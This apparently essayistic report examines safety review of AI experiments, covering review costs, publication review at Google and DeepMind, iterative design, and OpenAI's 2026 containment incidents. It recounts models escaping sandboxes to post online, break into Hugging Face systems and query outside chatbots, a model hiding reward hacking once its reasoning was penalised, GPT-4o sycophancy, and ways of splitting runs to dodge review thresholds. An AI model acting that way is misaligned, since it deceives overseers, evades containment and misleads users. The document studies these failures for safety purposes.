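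Researchers also complain that reviewers know less about the work than the person doing it. This is nearly always true of the details, and DORA says boards fail partly because people far removed from a change may not understand its implications. But a researcher can know an experiment well without knowing how it could cause harm. They may not know, for example, that another team connected the same cluster to the internet last week. Researchers also want their experiments to go ahead. Chollet thinks people tend to design tests that will prove them right. They are probably no more detached when they judge hazards. The complaint is a much better reason to choose reviewers who understand the work than to have no reviewers.

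Researchers can also point out that nearly all of their runs are harmless. Suppose one run in 1,000 is hazardous, and a good reviewer stops nine in ten hazardous runs but also wrongly stops 2% of harmless ones. Out of 10,000 runs, the reviewer will stop nine hazardous ones and about 200 harmless ones, so about 96% of the stops are mistakes. A researcher who does 1,000 runs a year will start about one hazardous run, probably without realising it, and have about 20 harmless ones blocked. This researcher will conclude that review is useless, even though it stops most hazardous runs.

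Whether review is worth the time depends on the harm it could prevent. At half an hour each, 10,000 reviews take 5,000 hours, or about 14 working weeks for every hazardous run stopped, before counting the researchers' delays. That is far too much time if the worst outcome is a crashed server, but very little if it is a stolen frontier model. The low hazard of most runs suggests that reviewers shouldn't divide their time equally among all runs, though it doesn't settle whether a laboratory should have review. DORA and Forrester also concluded that reviewers of software shouldn't divide their time equally.

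Competition is a reason to resist review that executives feel more directly than researchers. *The trillion-dollar AI safety paradox* (Mills, 2026) cites a Goldman Sachs estimate that companies will spend over $7 trillion on scaling AI in the next five years. To profit from that spending, frontier laboratories have to stay ahead of one another. Some people inside them are uncomfortable with the pace. Daniel Kokotajlo, who left OpenAI in 2024 over safety concerns and still gives talks to employees of AI companies, told Mills that these employees are in a "continuous process of conflicted feelings" about their work.

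The competitive argument against review is strongest when only one laboratory adopts a review, because that laboratory slows down while its rivals do not. If all of them had similar reviews, their relative positions would change little, but none can easily check what the others do. The argument is weaker for the largest runs, since a day's review before an 80-day run adds just over 1% to the total time. Because there is always a rival, accepting the argument without limits would also let a company refuse any check, even one that would prevent an accident that stops work for weeks.

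Competition also restricts outside reviewers. Anthropic told METR that its redactions removed confidential information that could speed up other developers. Partway through the review, Anthropic also dropped a planned check on how it divides its compute between capabilities and safety, before METR had reached a conclusion on the subject. METR took no payment from Anthropic, but acknowledged that criticising the redactions could affect its future access to companies.

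### Lessons from the review of papers

Many researchers have had more experience with review of their papers than with safety review of their experiments. A researcher can start the next experiment while a paper awaits approval, so H / (t + r) doesn't apply. The delay instead hurts the researcher's reputation outside the company and other people's chance to use the result. Paper review also comes too late to prevent an accident during the experiment, though it can stop dangerous information from spreading. Still, researchers who have had bad experiences with paper reviewers are likely to be suspicious when someone proposes reviewing experiments.

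A mild example is NeurIPS, one of the field's main conferences, which in 2020 began requiring every author to include a statement on the possible effects of their work on society. In the call for papers, quoted in the forum post *The recent NeurIPS call for papers requires authors to include a statement*, the organisers warned that they might reject a paper on ethical grounds regardless of its scientific quality.

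The statement lasted one year as a separate requirement. In *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist*, the next conference's chairs, Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues (2021), explained that authors wanted more guidance on doing research responsibly and more flexibility in how they discussed it. The chairs introduced questions about matters such as limitations, code and possible harms, which authors could answer with "yes", "no" or "n/a". They wanted to place "minimal burden on authors", built the questions into the paper template, and told reviewers not to punish honest answers. *Examining responsibility and deliberation* (2022) records that the conference now encouraged a discussion of negative effects but no longer required one.

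NeurIPS kept an ethics review for papers that somebody flagged. Ethics reviewers could comment but not reject, and only the chairs could turn a paper down on ethical grounds, in extreme cases. This limits the effort to papers where someone has already seen a problem. With over 9,400 submissions in 2020, even one hour of an author's time per statement would have added up to more than four years of full-time work. NeurIPS made its review easier to accept partly by asking authors for less. But an author can fill in a checklist in minutes without thinking about it, and making the explanations optional removed much of the evidence readers could have used to tell whether the author had thought about the answers.

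Authors at NeurIPS had little reason to suspect the organisers' motives, but at Google the motives behind review became the main issue. Insurance Journal's *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters investigation, describes an additional review that the company introduced that year. Google already checked papers for trade secrets. Now it also asked researchers to consult its legal, policy and public relations teams before pursuing topics such as face analysis or the categorisation of people by race, gender or political affiliation. The list also included the oil industry, China, Covid-19, self-driving vehicles, and bias in Google's own services. Because Google wanted the consultation before the work began, it was partly reviewing what people could study, as well as what they could publish.

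The edits that Reuters uncovered mostly protected Google's image. A senior manager told researchers who had written a study on recommendation systems, the software that suggests videos and other content, to "take great care to strike a positive tone". Their draft had warned that such systems can promote disinformation and political polarization. The published version said that they can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content", and the researchers had removed every reference to Google's products. Another group of researchers showed that language models can reveal personal data from their training text. They exchanged more than 100 emails with reviewers and removed a discussion of the legal risks before Google published the paper.

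Margaret Mitchell, a senior scientist who helped lead Google's AI ethics team, warned of "a serious problem of censorship" if the grounds for blocking papers had nothing to do with scientific quality. Timnit Gebru, the team's other leader, had just left after a dispute over a paper on the harms of language models. Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Reuters couldn't establish whether the paper had gone through the sensitive-topics review. Jeff Dean, by then a senior vice president, said the paper described potential harms without discussing efforts to address them. He also promised to improve paper review because "too many checks and balances can become cumbersome". Dean, who wrote the scale of waiting times, thus treated the problem partly as friction, but Mitchell objected to what the reviewers wanted changed, which a faster review would not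 have resolved.

In 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had tightened its rules on publishing. The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025) says the newspaper's sources were seven current and former scientists at the company. According to Investing.com's summary, *Google’s DeepMind slows research publications to maintain AI edge* (2025), researchers needed several approvals, and DeepMind held some papers back for six months. ITdaily's *Gemini Above All* adds that DeepMind blocked papers that gave away secrets of its Gemini models or compared them unfavourably with rivals. DeepMind also blocked some that revealed weaknesses in other companies' systems, to avoid seeming hostile. One anonymous source called a ban on publishing "a career killer for a researcher".

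DeepMind replied that its policy had changed but that it still shares a great deal of research, and said it was balancing its commitment to research against strategic and competitive interests. A company has good reason to keep trade secrets, but suppressing unflattering comparisons is harder to defend. A researcher whose paper never clears review may not learn which of these reasons applied.

Nicholas Carlini, a well-known security researcher, had left DeepMind a few weeks before the newspaper's report. In *Career Update*, Carlini (2025) wrote that getting papers approved had become considerably harder during seven years at the company. Outsiders might not have noticed, because Carlini kept publishing, but Carlini managed this only by being willing to "force my way through, regardless of what the rules say". Carlini praised colleagues and immediate managers but blamed the leadership for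 not believing that machine learning security research should be open by default.

Carlini moved to Anthropic, which also doesn't publish its work on training better models. Carlini accepted that restriction and was attracted by the fact that Anthropic seemed willing to publish safety research, but admitted to having received assurances that other recruits might not get. Carlini, who has spent years looking for ways AI systems can cause harm, seems to have objected to the purpose of the earlier review rather than to review itself.

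The Google and DeepMind cases give researchers good reason to ask whom a reviewer works for. Legal and public relations reviewers will tend to see a published warning about a product as a risk, whereas a safety reviewer should see it as useful. If the same people do both jobs, researchers can't tell whether a refusal protects the public or the company. These cases don't show that a safety review of experiments would go the same way, but a laboratory that introduces one will have to overcome researchers' suspicion of reviewers.

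### How people get round a review they dislike

Researchers who can't avoid review change how they work to accommodate it, and a laboratory has to count these changes among review's drawbacks. The best-documented change is larger batches. A researcher who has to wait a day for each request will naturally put ten experiments into each one. If the reviewer still spends half an hour per request, each experiment gets three minutes of attention. DORA warns software companies that responding to the resulting failures with more approvals creates a vicious cycle.

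When only work above a certain size needs review, people have a reason to keep their work below that size. O'Reilly's *Change control in DevOps* describes how software developers came to do this without anyone intending to cheat. Companies designed their approval procedures for big, infrequent changes and let small ones pass "under the bar". Developers then began breaking big changes into many small ones, because small changes are safer and easier to fix. As a result, most of the work consisted of changes that the procedures had treated as exceptions.

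A machine learning researcher could do the same with compute. Suppose a laboratory reviews every run of more than 1,000 GPU hours. Training software routinely saves a model's state so that a run can resume after a crash, and a researcher could use this to split a 5,000-hour run into five 1,000-hour jobs. None would need review, and the finished model would be the same. Reviewers would have trouble proving evasion, since there are good reasons to train in stages and look at the results in between. A limit on total compute per model would be harder to avoid than a limit on each job.

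Researchers can also avoid topics that attract review. At Google in 2020, someone choosing between a study of bias in YouTube's recommendations and a study of how to make them faster would have known that the bias study would involve the lawyers. People can drop a topic without anyone forbidding it, and no record of rejections includes the papers they never write. A laboratory that reviews experiments by how alarming they sound could discourage safety research in the same way. To find out whether a model will deceive its users, a team has to try to make it deceive someone, and that will sound worse in a proposal than a routine attempt to make the model more capable. If the alarming proposal takes a week to approve and the routine one can start at once, some researchers will choose the routine one.

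Others push ahead despite the review, as Carlini did. This worked because Carlini, as he acknowledged, was an established researcher who could risk annoying the leadership and had other jobs to go to. A junior colleague with an equally good paper would have been more likely to give up. If determined people can ignore a review, it slows down mainly those who respect it, and everyone else learns that the rules are negotiable. Ignoring the review of a paper may lead to an embarrassing publication or a valuable one, but a person who ignores the reviewer of an experiment on a frontier model may also be the one most convinced, wrongly, that nothing can go wrong.

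## Is fast iteration itself a way to make AI safe?

Researchers also object to review on safety grounds. Many of them think fast iteration is how AI becomes safer, so delaying an experiment can delay the discovery of a danger or a remedy for it. Perez's advice about overnight runs, for example, is for safety researchers. If the objection is right, a laboratory that slows everything down to be careful could end up less safe.

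### The case for finding failures by experiment

Machine learning researchers rely on experiments because the field lacks theory, and this lack affects safety work too. In *How we think about safety and alignment*, OpenAI says it doesn't assume theory can predict every problem, and prefers "taking incremental steps, while measuring and testing continuously".

For a new model, this means giving it to a few people first and letting more people in as the developer finds and fixes problems. If a fault is equally likely to harm any user on any day, then

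people harmed = users × daily chance of harm × days until the fix

Suppose a fault has a one in 100,000 chance of harming each user each day (all numbers in this example are invented). With 500 million users and 30 days before the fix, it harms 150,000 people. With a million users and a fix within two days, it harms 20. Starting small and correcting quickly can therefore prevent most of the harm even when nobody foresaw the fault.

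The best recent example comes from OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026). When staff began using a model that could work alone for very long periods, they saw failures that the company's tests had missed. In one case, the model found a better way to lower the learning rate while working on the NanoGPT speedrun contest. OpenAI had told it to post the results only to Slack, a workplace chat system, but it followed the contest's instructions to post on GitHub, a public website for code. It spent an hour finding a weakness in its sandbox, the software barrier around it, and then published the result.

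OpenAI suspended access to the model and turned the failures into new tests. It had noticed that its models got worse at remembering instructions during long tasks, so it trained this one to retain them. It also built a monitor that follows a task from start to finish, because steps that each look acceptable can still lead to something nobody would approve. OpenAI then replayed a small set of situations where the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misbehaviour, and OpenAI judged everything they missed to be minor. It restored access for a limited group, and several weeks later it had seen no serious circumvention.

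OpenAI also found that when the model improved on the new tests, it behaved more safely in actual use. This is good evidence for learning from failures, although OpenAI was judging its own work and gave no figures for the improvement. Careful planning would probably not have done as well, because few people writing tests in advance would have thought to check whether a model would follow a contest's rules over its developer's instructions.

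A team that can test a safety remedy overnight will find a good one sooner. But faster iteration also speeds up the work that makes models more capable. If a laboratory completes 20 safety experiments for each new model and then doubles the speed of all its work, it will still complete 20 per model. It will complete more only if safety work speeds up more than capabilities work, and the Superalignment team's trouble getting compute suggests this won't happen automatically.

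### Wentworth's objection

John Wentworth (2022), in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails*, agrees that people in most technical fields succeed by trying a design, seeing what goes wrong and trying again. Wentworth thinks humanity will probably survive if this also works for AI, because people will see the problems and fix them. He concludes that AI is most likely to kill everyone in situations where iteration fails, and that people who want to reduce the risk of extinction should concentrate on those situations.

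Some invented numbers make the argument easier to judge.

| | Iteration works | Iteration fails |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of being in this situation | 80% | 20% |
| Chance of catastrophe if so | 2% | 40% |
| Contribution to the total risk | 1.6 points | 8 points |

Situations where iteration fails account for five-sixths of the total risk of 9.6%, as Wentworth would expect. But halving the risk where iteration works would lower the total by 0.8 percentage points, as would cutting the risk by a tenth where iteration fails. Researchers usually make faster progress when they get feedback, so the problems where iteration works may still deserve a lot of their time.

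Wentworth's division is also too sharp. Problems differ by degree in how quickly and reliably they give feedback, and researchers can sometimes get feedback on a difficult problem by building a small version of it. Even the safer situations need work, because people don't always fix the problems they can see.

The objection still shows that iteration isn't safe in every case. A team can rely on it only if failures are visible, appear soon, leave people able to carry on, and can be fixed.

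### How each condition can fail

Wentworth thinks one of the most likely ways for alignment to go wrong is that a company notices a problem and trains its model until nobody can notice the problem any more. In Wentworth's analogy, a software executive pays developers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The developers stop reporting errors, so the dashboard looks better while the customers' experience gradually gets worse.

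Wentworth makes the same complaint about reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people rate a model's answers and training makes highly rated answers more likely. This corrects faults raters notice, but it can favour faults they consistently overlook. For this reason, Wentworth calls the method "uniquely terrible" among alignment schemes. That seems too strong, because a developer can look for the overlooked faults with tests not used in training.

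The developer still has to know what to test for. Wentworth imagines someone who asks an AI to design a cheap fusion generator, builds it, finds that it works perfectly, and publishes the plans without ever thinking to ask whether the design could easily become a bomb. More tests of how well it generates power wouldn't raise the question. Asking another AI for warnings may not help much either, since a person with too little background knowledge can't tell a sound warning from a false one.

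Small trials limit the harm a fault can do, but they also make rare faults harder to detect. If a fault harms one user in 100,000 each day, a trial with 1,000 people has only about a 1% chance of revealing it on any given day.

Other failures appear too late for fast iteration to catch. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, but its effects on people became clear only after decades of large-scale use. No short laboratory test would have revealed them. A chatbot that gradually made its users worse at thinking for themselves could likewise pass any week-long test.

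A failure may also be too severe for anyone to learn from it. If AI capabilities jump suddenly, developers may have to get the first very powerful system right on the first attempt. One reply is that a release looks like a jump only to users, because its developers have seen many versions in between. This is reassuring only if developers have time to act on what they see, and gradual progress can still be very fast. METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as before, which suggests that developers will have less time between one level of capability and the next.

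Finally, a developer may notice a failure immediately and still be unable to undo it. OpenAI quickly closed the model's entry on GitHub, but other speedrun contestants had already read it. Six successive record submissions cite it, including one by Claude Opus 4.7, which Prime Intellect was testing on the contest. A better training schedule does no harm when it spreads, but a company would be no more able to recall a stolen model or instructions for making a weapon.

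People who favour iteration often reply that weaker models show the same failures earlier and do less damage, so developers can study cheating or deception in today's models and prepare remedies for stronger ones. OpenAI's experience supports this only in part. Its earlier models apparently also started on the public post, but stopped when they couldn't get through the sandbox. A researcher who read those attempts closely might have noticed that the models were following the wrong instructions, but one who looked only at the outcome would have concluded that the sandbox worked.

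### The update that flattered ChatGPT's users

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began to release an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The updated model was sycophantic, meaning that it pleased users even when this was bad for them. It flattered them, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the problem, put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* cites a Bloomberg report that ChatGPT wrote affirmations celebrating hunger when a user who was pretending to have an eating disorder asked for them.

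OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update combined several changes, each of which had looked beneficial on its own. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the training rewards. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

The company had checked the update in several ways before releasing it.

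| Check | What OpenAI learned |
|---|---|
| Fixed tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| A/B test, in which a small number of users tried the new model | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on sessions with expert testers | Some testers said the behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone and style |
| A release test for sycophancy | OpenAI had none, although staff had discussed the risk |

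OpenAI gave more weight to encouraging numbers than to a few experts' unease, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it appeared. OpenAI judges such tests partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and it had just trained the model to earn better ratings, so a model that had learned to flatter people would probably do well. Wentworth quotes the alignment researcher Paul Christiano on this kind of problem. People can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would be good for Bob, because nobody can measure that quickly. OpenAI gave a similar diagnosis, saying it had "focused too much on short-term feedback", as quoted in a post on its user forum, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025).

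Quick correction did limit the harm. OpenAI finished the release on a Friday and by Sunday could see that something was wrong. That night it removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions ChatGPT receives before every conversation. On Monday it started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. A company that updated its models once a year and had no way to reverse a release would have done far worse. But restoring the old model couldn't help anyone who had already acted on bad advice.

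OpenAI then changed how it approves updates. It added tests for sycophancy and promised to treat faults such as deception and unreliability as reasons to block a release, even when the A/B test looked good and the only evidence was an expert's judgement. This gave more weight to the expert testers, who had been the only part of the process to give a warning. OpenAI also planned to let volunteers try some models before release.

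### The penalty that taught a model to say less

OpenAI's users could see that ChatGPT was flattering them. An accident that Google described in October 2026 was harder to notice, because the most obvious measure improved as the problem got worse.

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers read it because a model will often mention there that it is taking a shortcut, such as getting a broken program to pass its tests without fixing it. Such shortcuts are called reward hacking, because the model gets the reward without doing the task properly. In one training run, Google mistakenly applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's reasoning. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, gave this accident as an example of why Google doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

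*Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (2026) quotes the passage containing these figures from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026). The run was small and had no part in any product.

| Measure | Change during training |
|---|---|
| Open discussion of shortcuts, measured by hacking-related terms | Down 61% |
| Features of the solutions that are associated with shortcuts | Up 26% |
| Share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them | From 11.2% to 36.4% |

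In a similar run where the grader had no access to the reasoning, the model kept discussing shortcuts about as much as before, so the penalty probably caused it to stop discussing them in the other run.

If the features in the second row are a fair guide to the number of shortcuts, there would be 1,260 shortcuts at the end of training for every 1,000 at the start. Those the model didn't mention would have risen fourfold, from 112 to about 459, while those it mentioned would have fallen only from 888 to about 801. A researcher who counted words would have reported a large improvement even though the model was cheating more.

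Reviewers who concentrated on expensive runs or dangerous subjects would have let this run through, because it was small and the hazard was a setting that controlled which parts of the model's output the grader could see. A team that wanted fewer shortcuts and relied on the word count would have kept the setting and perhaps used it on the next model. An automated system like Karpathy's, which keeps any change that improves the score, would have kept it too.

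Google's researchers found the problem by analysing an existing run and comparing it with another. Small experiments were therefore an excellent way to study this failure, once somebody thought to examine the solutions as well as the reasoning.

Anthropic made a similar mistake and took longer to notice. *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*, by the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, reviews the company's disclosures. (CoT stands for chain of thought, another name for the written reasoning.) A technical error exposed the reasoning to the reward system in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview, and it also affected two earlier models, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic discovered this error only after finding a separate one that had exposed a tiny fraction of Opus 4.6's reasoning.

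Redwood Research estimates that someone who read 100 random examples of what the reward system received would probably have caught the larger error. If 8% of examples are faulty, a sample of 100 has a more than 99.9% chance (1 − 0.92¹⁰⁰) of including at least one, though the reader would have needed to know that the reasoning shouldn't be there. The same check would have had at most a 1% chance of finding the smaller error, which affected fewer than one example in 10,000. Redwood Research thinks that in a couple of weeks, one person could have set up a fairly reliable process for catching such faults before training. It also notes that Anthropic hadn't relied much on written reasoning in its risk assessment, so protecting that reasoning was not a priority.

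Anthropic had trained several models with the larger error, but the training hadn't revealed it. A team can repeat Ng's loop at any speed and still miss a fault that doesn't affect anything it measures.

In December, Cawley (2026) reported in *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* that OpenAI's and Anthropic's newest models are far less likely to cheat on complex tasks. One would hope for this kind of progress from repeatedly finding failures and training against them. But Google's accident shows why researchers have to check such progress against what models do, since a model can learn to stop mentioning its shortcuts long before it learns to stop taking them.

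### Shorter tests before release

Tests before a release may still catch faults that survive training, if the developer allows enough time for testing. In July 2024, the Washington Post reported that OpenAI had squeezed its tests for catastrophic risks in the original GPT-4o into one week to meet a May launch date. The Post also reported that OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the tests began. "We basically failed at the process," said one of the three people who described the events anonymously.

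A member of OpenAI's testing team said that a week had been long enough to complete the tests and that the team had held practice runs beforehand. The team member added that if the results had been alarming, the company would have launched an earlier version that it had already tested, but conceded that "this (was) just not the best way to do it". A spokesperson denied that OpenAI had cut corners and said it would allow more time in future.

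In April 2025, two weeks before the sycophantic update, the Financial Times reported that testing time had become even shorter, citing eight people familiar with the tests. *Need Longer AI Testing Time* (Goldbach, 2025) quotes the article's opening, which says that staff and outside groups had recently had "just days" to test new models, compared with several months previously. City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in 'reckless' AI push* reports that GPT-4 had six months of testing and quotes one current tester as saying, "This is when we should be more cautious, not less".

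The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises two further complaints. The first is that OpenAI promised to test whether people could adapt its models for purposes such as making biological weapons, which requires extra training on special data, but ran such tests only on older, less capable models. The second is that it ran some tests on checkpoints, versions saved before training was complete, instead of the models it released.

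OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models and that automation had made testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. The point about automation is fair, because a program can run in an hour what once took a team a week, and the number of days is therefore a poor measure of how much testing took place. But METR, which had tested OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini models, said it had done the work "in a relatively short time" with simple tools, in remarks quoted in Briefly's *OpenAI partner says it had relatively little time to test*. It expected that more effort would have drawn better performance from o3.

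Some parts of testing are also hard to speed up. People need time to think of failures that no existing test covers, and expert testers need time to turn a feeling that something is off into evidence. Models that work for days at a stretch also take longer to test. If one task takes three days (an invented figure), testers can run many copies of it side by side in a week, but they have time for only two rounds in sequence, using what they learned from the first to design the second. Even OpenAI's speedrun upload took the model an hour of trying, so a ten-minute version of the test would have missed it.

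OpenAI has changed its testing since then. In a November 2025 account of its outside testing, OpenAI said it gives independent organisations early checkpoints and versions with fewer safeguards so that they can assess a model's underlying capabilities. Some testers can also read the model's written reasoning. In August 2026, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), OpenAI delayed the release of its Astra model because hackers might misuse it. Anthropic had just disclosed its own security breaches and said it had stopped testing its AI on cybersecurity problems.

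OpenAI and METR now agree that tests before release can't be enough by themselves. METR said so in its 2025 remarks, and in July 2026 OpenAI recommended combining such tests with limited, closely watched use and the ability to withdraw a model. But the speedrun upload happened during an internal evaluation, before any release, so a longer release test would have come too late to prevent it.

### When the cycle needs an outside check

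A researcher can turn the four conditions into questions to answer before starting an experiment:

- If this goes wrong, what will show it, and could the experiment itself distort that measure?
- Will the failure appear before anyone makes a decision that depends on the result?
- What is the worst that could happen in the meantime?
- Can the team put everything back as it was?

If the answers are reassuring, the researcher should start, since they will learn more from a failure than from a discussion. When the measure is doubtful, someone needs to check the results with a method that the training couldn't have influenced. When failures may appear late, researchers should keep observing and limit how many people or projects come to depend on the result. If the harm could be severe or permanent, the check has to come before the experiment, because finding the failure quickly won't help enough.

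| Case | Would the team see the failure in time? | Could it undo the harm? | Useful outside check |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small GAN produces identical pictures | Yes, within about an hour | Yes, by running it again | None |
| The GPT-4o update | Only after release | Mostly, but not for users who had acted on bad advice | Expert testers who can stop a release |
| Google's penalty on written reasoning | Not from the word count | Yes, in a small run | Someone who inspects the solutions |
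| The speedrun upload | Only once the model had posted it | No, because others had copied the result | Someone who tries to break the sandbox before the run |

Most small experiments pass, and the researcher can answer the questions in a minute without consulting anyone. The first question is the hardest to answer honestly, because a hidden failure looks like success to someone hoping for it. It is especially hard for experiments that change how a laboratory trains, grades or monitors a model, since a mistake there can distort the measurements that would have revealed it. Someone other than the designer should answer it for those experiments, even if the run is small and takes half an hour.

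## What happened when OpenAI put safety checks inside its research work in 2026?

In July 2026, during an internal test of cybersecurity skills, OpenAI models got past the controls meant to keep them off the internet and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI called this a "warning shot", according to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026). Over the next few months, the company added safety checks to research already under way and published an unusual amount about the burden of these checks and who had to carry them out.

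### From a halt to restarts, one workload at a time

OpenAI began by immediately pausing frontier-model inference on its research clusters for any run that could execute code or use tools with a route to the internet, according to its 18 August statement, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). Inference means running a model to get output. Tests depend on it, and so does reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding what it does well.

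The halt covered runs based on what they could do, not how much compute they used, so it included even a half-hour test of a frontier model that could run code.

OpenAI restored a more limited way of executing code "fairly quickly". It then reviewed each workload (a job or group of similar jobs on its clusters) to decide whether it could safely resume. Some restarted under the new controls, and others needed changes first. Before July, researchers could normally start such a run unless something prevented it, but now the work stayed stopped until somebody cleared it.

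Clearing workloads takes far less effort than clearing runs, though it still takes time. In an invented example, a laboratory has 50 workloads with 200 runs a month in each, and checking one workload takes a reviewer two working days. Ten reviewers would finish in two working weeks. If they instead spent half an hour on each of the month's 10,000 runs, they would need more than twelve weeks, and researchers would submit many more runs in that time.

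During this work, OpenAI also found that it could not rule out that Astra, its next major model, had reached the "Critical" level of cyber capability. This is the highest level in its Preparedness Framework, the policy that matches safeguards to a model's abilities. A model at this level can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets, given only a general goal. OpenAI said Astra had played no part in the Hugging Face incident. *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (Axios, 2026) reports that on 7 August the company paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements and said it would slow Astra's development until it had the right safeguards.

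In the August statement, OpenAI also disclosed that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. It used the time to strengthen its research environments, attack them to find weaknesses, and extend its monitoring. It was still delaying its largest planned reinforcement learning run while it ran smaller-scale training and tests to check how the model behaved and whether the safeguards worked.

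Researchers often use small experiments to decide whether a large one is worth the compute. OpenAI used them here to decide whether a large one was safe. Safety is harder to predict this way, because the model in a small experiment may lack the abilities that would make a larger model dangerous.

On 18 August, a significant number of Astra workloads were still waiting for OpenAI to move them into the new environments. OpenAI gave priority to safety and alignment work. The order matters because a halt on frontier models with tools also stops research into how those models misbehave. OpenAI gave no figures for how much safety work moved early, but it did favour that work when secure computing was scarce. The Superalignment team could seldom count on such priority.

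### What the new checks cost

OpenAI wrote that meeting the new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research". It did not quantify the cost or say how many experiments it had lost. Some of Astra's compute probably went to other work, since its GPU allocation fell by more than half in the week after 7 August while the allocation to other models increased.

OpenAI said that before July it had concentrated its monitoring on staff use of frontier models and on frontier reinforcement learning runs, which it considered most risky. It had not monitored every run in which a model used tools. The July test was an evaluation, so it may not have been monitored.

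Under the new system, fast detectors examine a model's internal activity at every token it produces. They pass anything suspicious to automated investigators, which use more compute to examine the model's actions, its available reasoning and the whole sequence of events. By mid-August, OpenAI required this monitoring for all reinforcement learning and evaluations with tools on models at least as capable as Sol, a model from earlier in the year. For Astra, it required monitoring whenever anyone ran the model with tools.

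OpenAI estimated that monitoring requires roughly 20% as much compute as the inference being monitored, though this varies widely between workloads. A hypothetical laboratory with 1,200 GPUs for this inference could use 1,000 for research and 200 for monitoring, losing a sixth of its capacity. Monitoring adds a smaller percentage to a whole training run, because updating the model's parameters also takes compute. If inference accounts for 60% of a run's compute, monitoring adds about 12% to the total.

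eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* treats the 20% as an increase in compute overhead during development generally, which probably overstates it. eWeek also reports OpenAI's assurance that it would not pass the cost directly to customers.

A sixth of the capacity is a lot of compute, but monitoring slows researchers much less than waiting for a person would. In the earlier example, eight-hour reviews cut a researcher's experiments from 20 a week to four. With monitoring, the same researcher would still complete about 17 if compute were the only limit, and all 20 with spare GPUs.

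When the monitoring system detects a serious concern, OpenAI aims to alert people within 30 minutes. If a model has probably crossed a critical security boundary, the alert gets the highest priority and goes to the safety, security and research teams at once. OpenAI expects those teams to pause the work unless they can establish within 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

Under this rule, staff stop a run when they are in doubt. A false alarm will therefore stop a harmless run unless staff can explain it in time, which gives researchers a practical reason to keep runs easy to understand. The rule still relies on tired or busy people to act when the half-hour is up.

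### The September pause

On 20 September, an AI agent that was being trained used a gap in its isolation to send questions to an outside chatbot. According to 日本時事新聞, OpenAI's monitoring detected this within 15 minutes and a person began checking three minutes later, but staff took about two and a half hours to stop the job. If this was a highest-priority alert, they took about five times as long as the August rule allowed.

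OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models until 1 October, while it looked for the cause and added blocks in two independent layers. This pause covered more kinds of work than the two-week one, even though the agent's action was much less serious than breaking into another company.

The episode is evidence both for and against the new checks. A model had still found a way out after more than two months of work on isolation, but OpenAI had a person looking at the problem within about 18 minutes. On July 4, an internal service that the models were misusing broke down, and the company began to treat the trouble as a security incident the next day. Monitoring had improved considerably more than how quickly people decided what to do.

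Together the two pauses lasted nearly four weeks. They covered different work, so OpenAI did not lose four weeks of all its research, but the total gives some idea of how long an accident can delay research. A one-day check before each large run would add up to the same delay after about 26 runs, done one after another. However, a one-day check might not have found either weakness, and the September one went unnoticed despite a good deal of deliberate searching.

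The public learned of the September pause about a week after it began. 凤凰网's *OpenAI提出前沿AI训练安全指导原则* (2026), a short Chinese news article, reports that OpenAI announced the pause on the same day as a set of guidelines for approving future training.

### The safety-case guidelines

OpenAI published the guidelines on 28 September. They concern safety cases, which are structured, evidence-backed arguments that an activity is acceptably safe. Aviation and nuclear power already use them. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* says that structured safety documentation "should be required" before anyone continues a frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls a full safety case an "aspirational north star", because models develop in unexpected ways at each new level of capability and nobody can yet argue for their safety as rigorously as for an aircraft's.

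According to the Chinese journalist 卜 in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a case should explain how training discourages bad behaviour, how the environment contains the model, and how monitoring would catch a failure. The training part includes looking for faulty tasks that reward cheating and checking whether the model behaves differently when it recognises a test. The laboratory should also keep tamper-proof records of what its models did, so that investigators can trace a failure later.

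The team that trains the model presumably writes the case, since that team has to answer criticisms of it. Another team member writes a dissenting report, looking for flaws in the argument and estimating the risk independently. After the training team responds, the case goes to several senior people, including a head or vice president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist. Any one of them can veto the run.

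One reviewer's veto can stop even a project that leaders rank first. Two of these three reviewers have research jobs, but the head of safety doesn't need their agreement to block a project.
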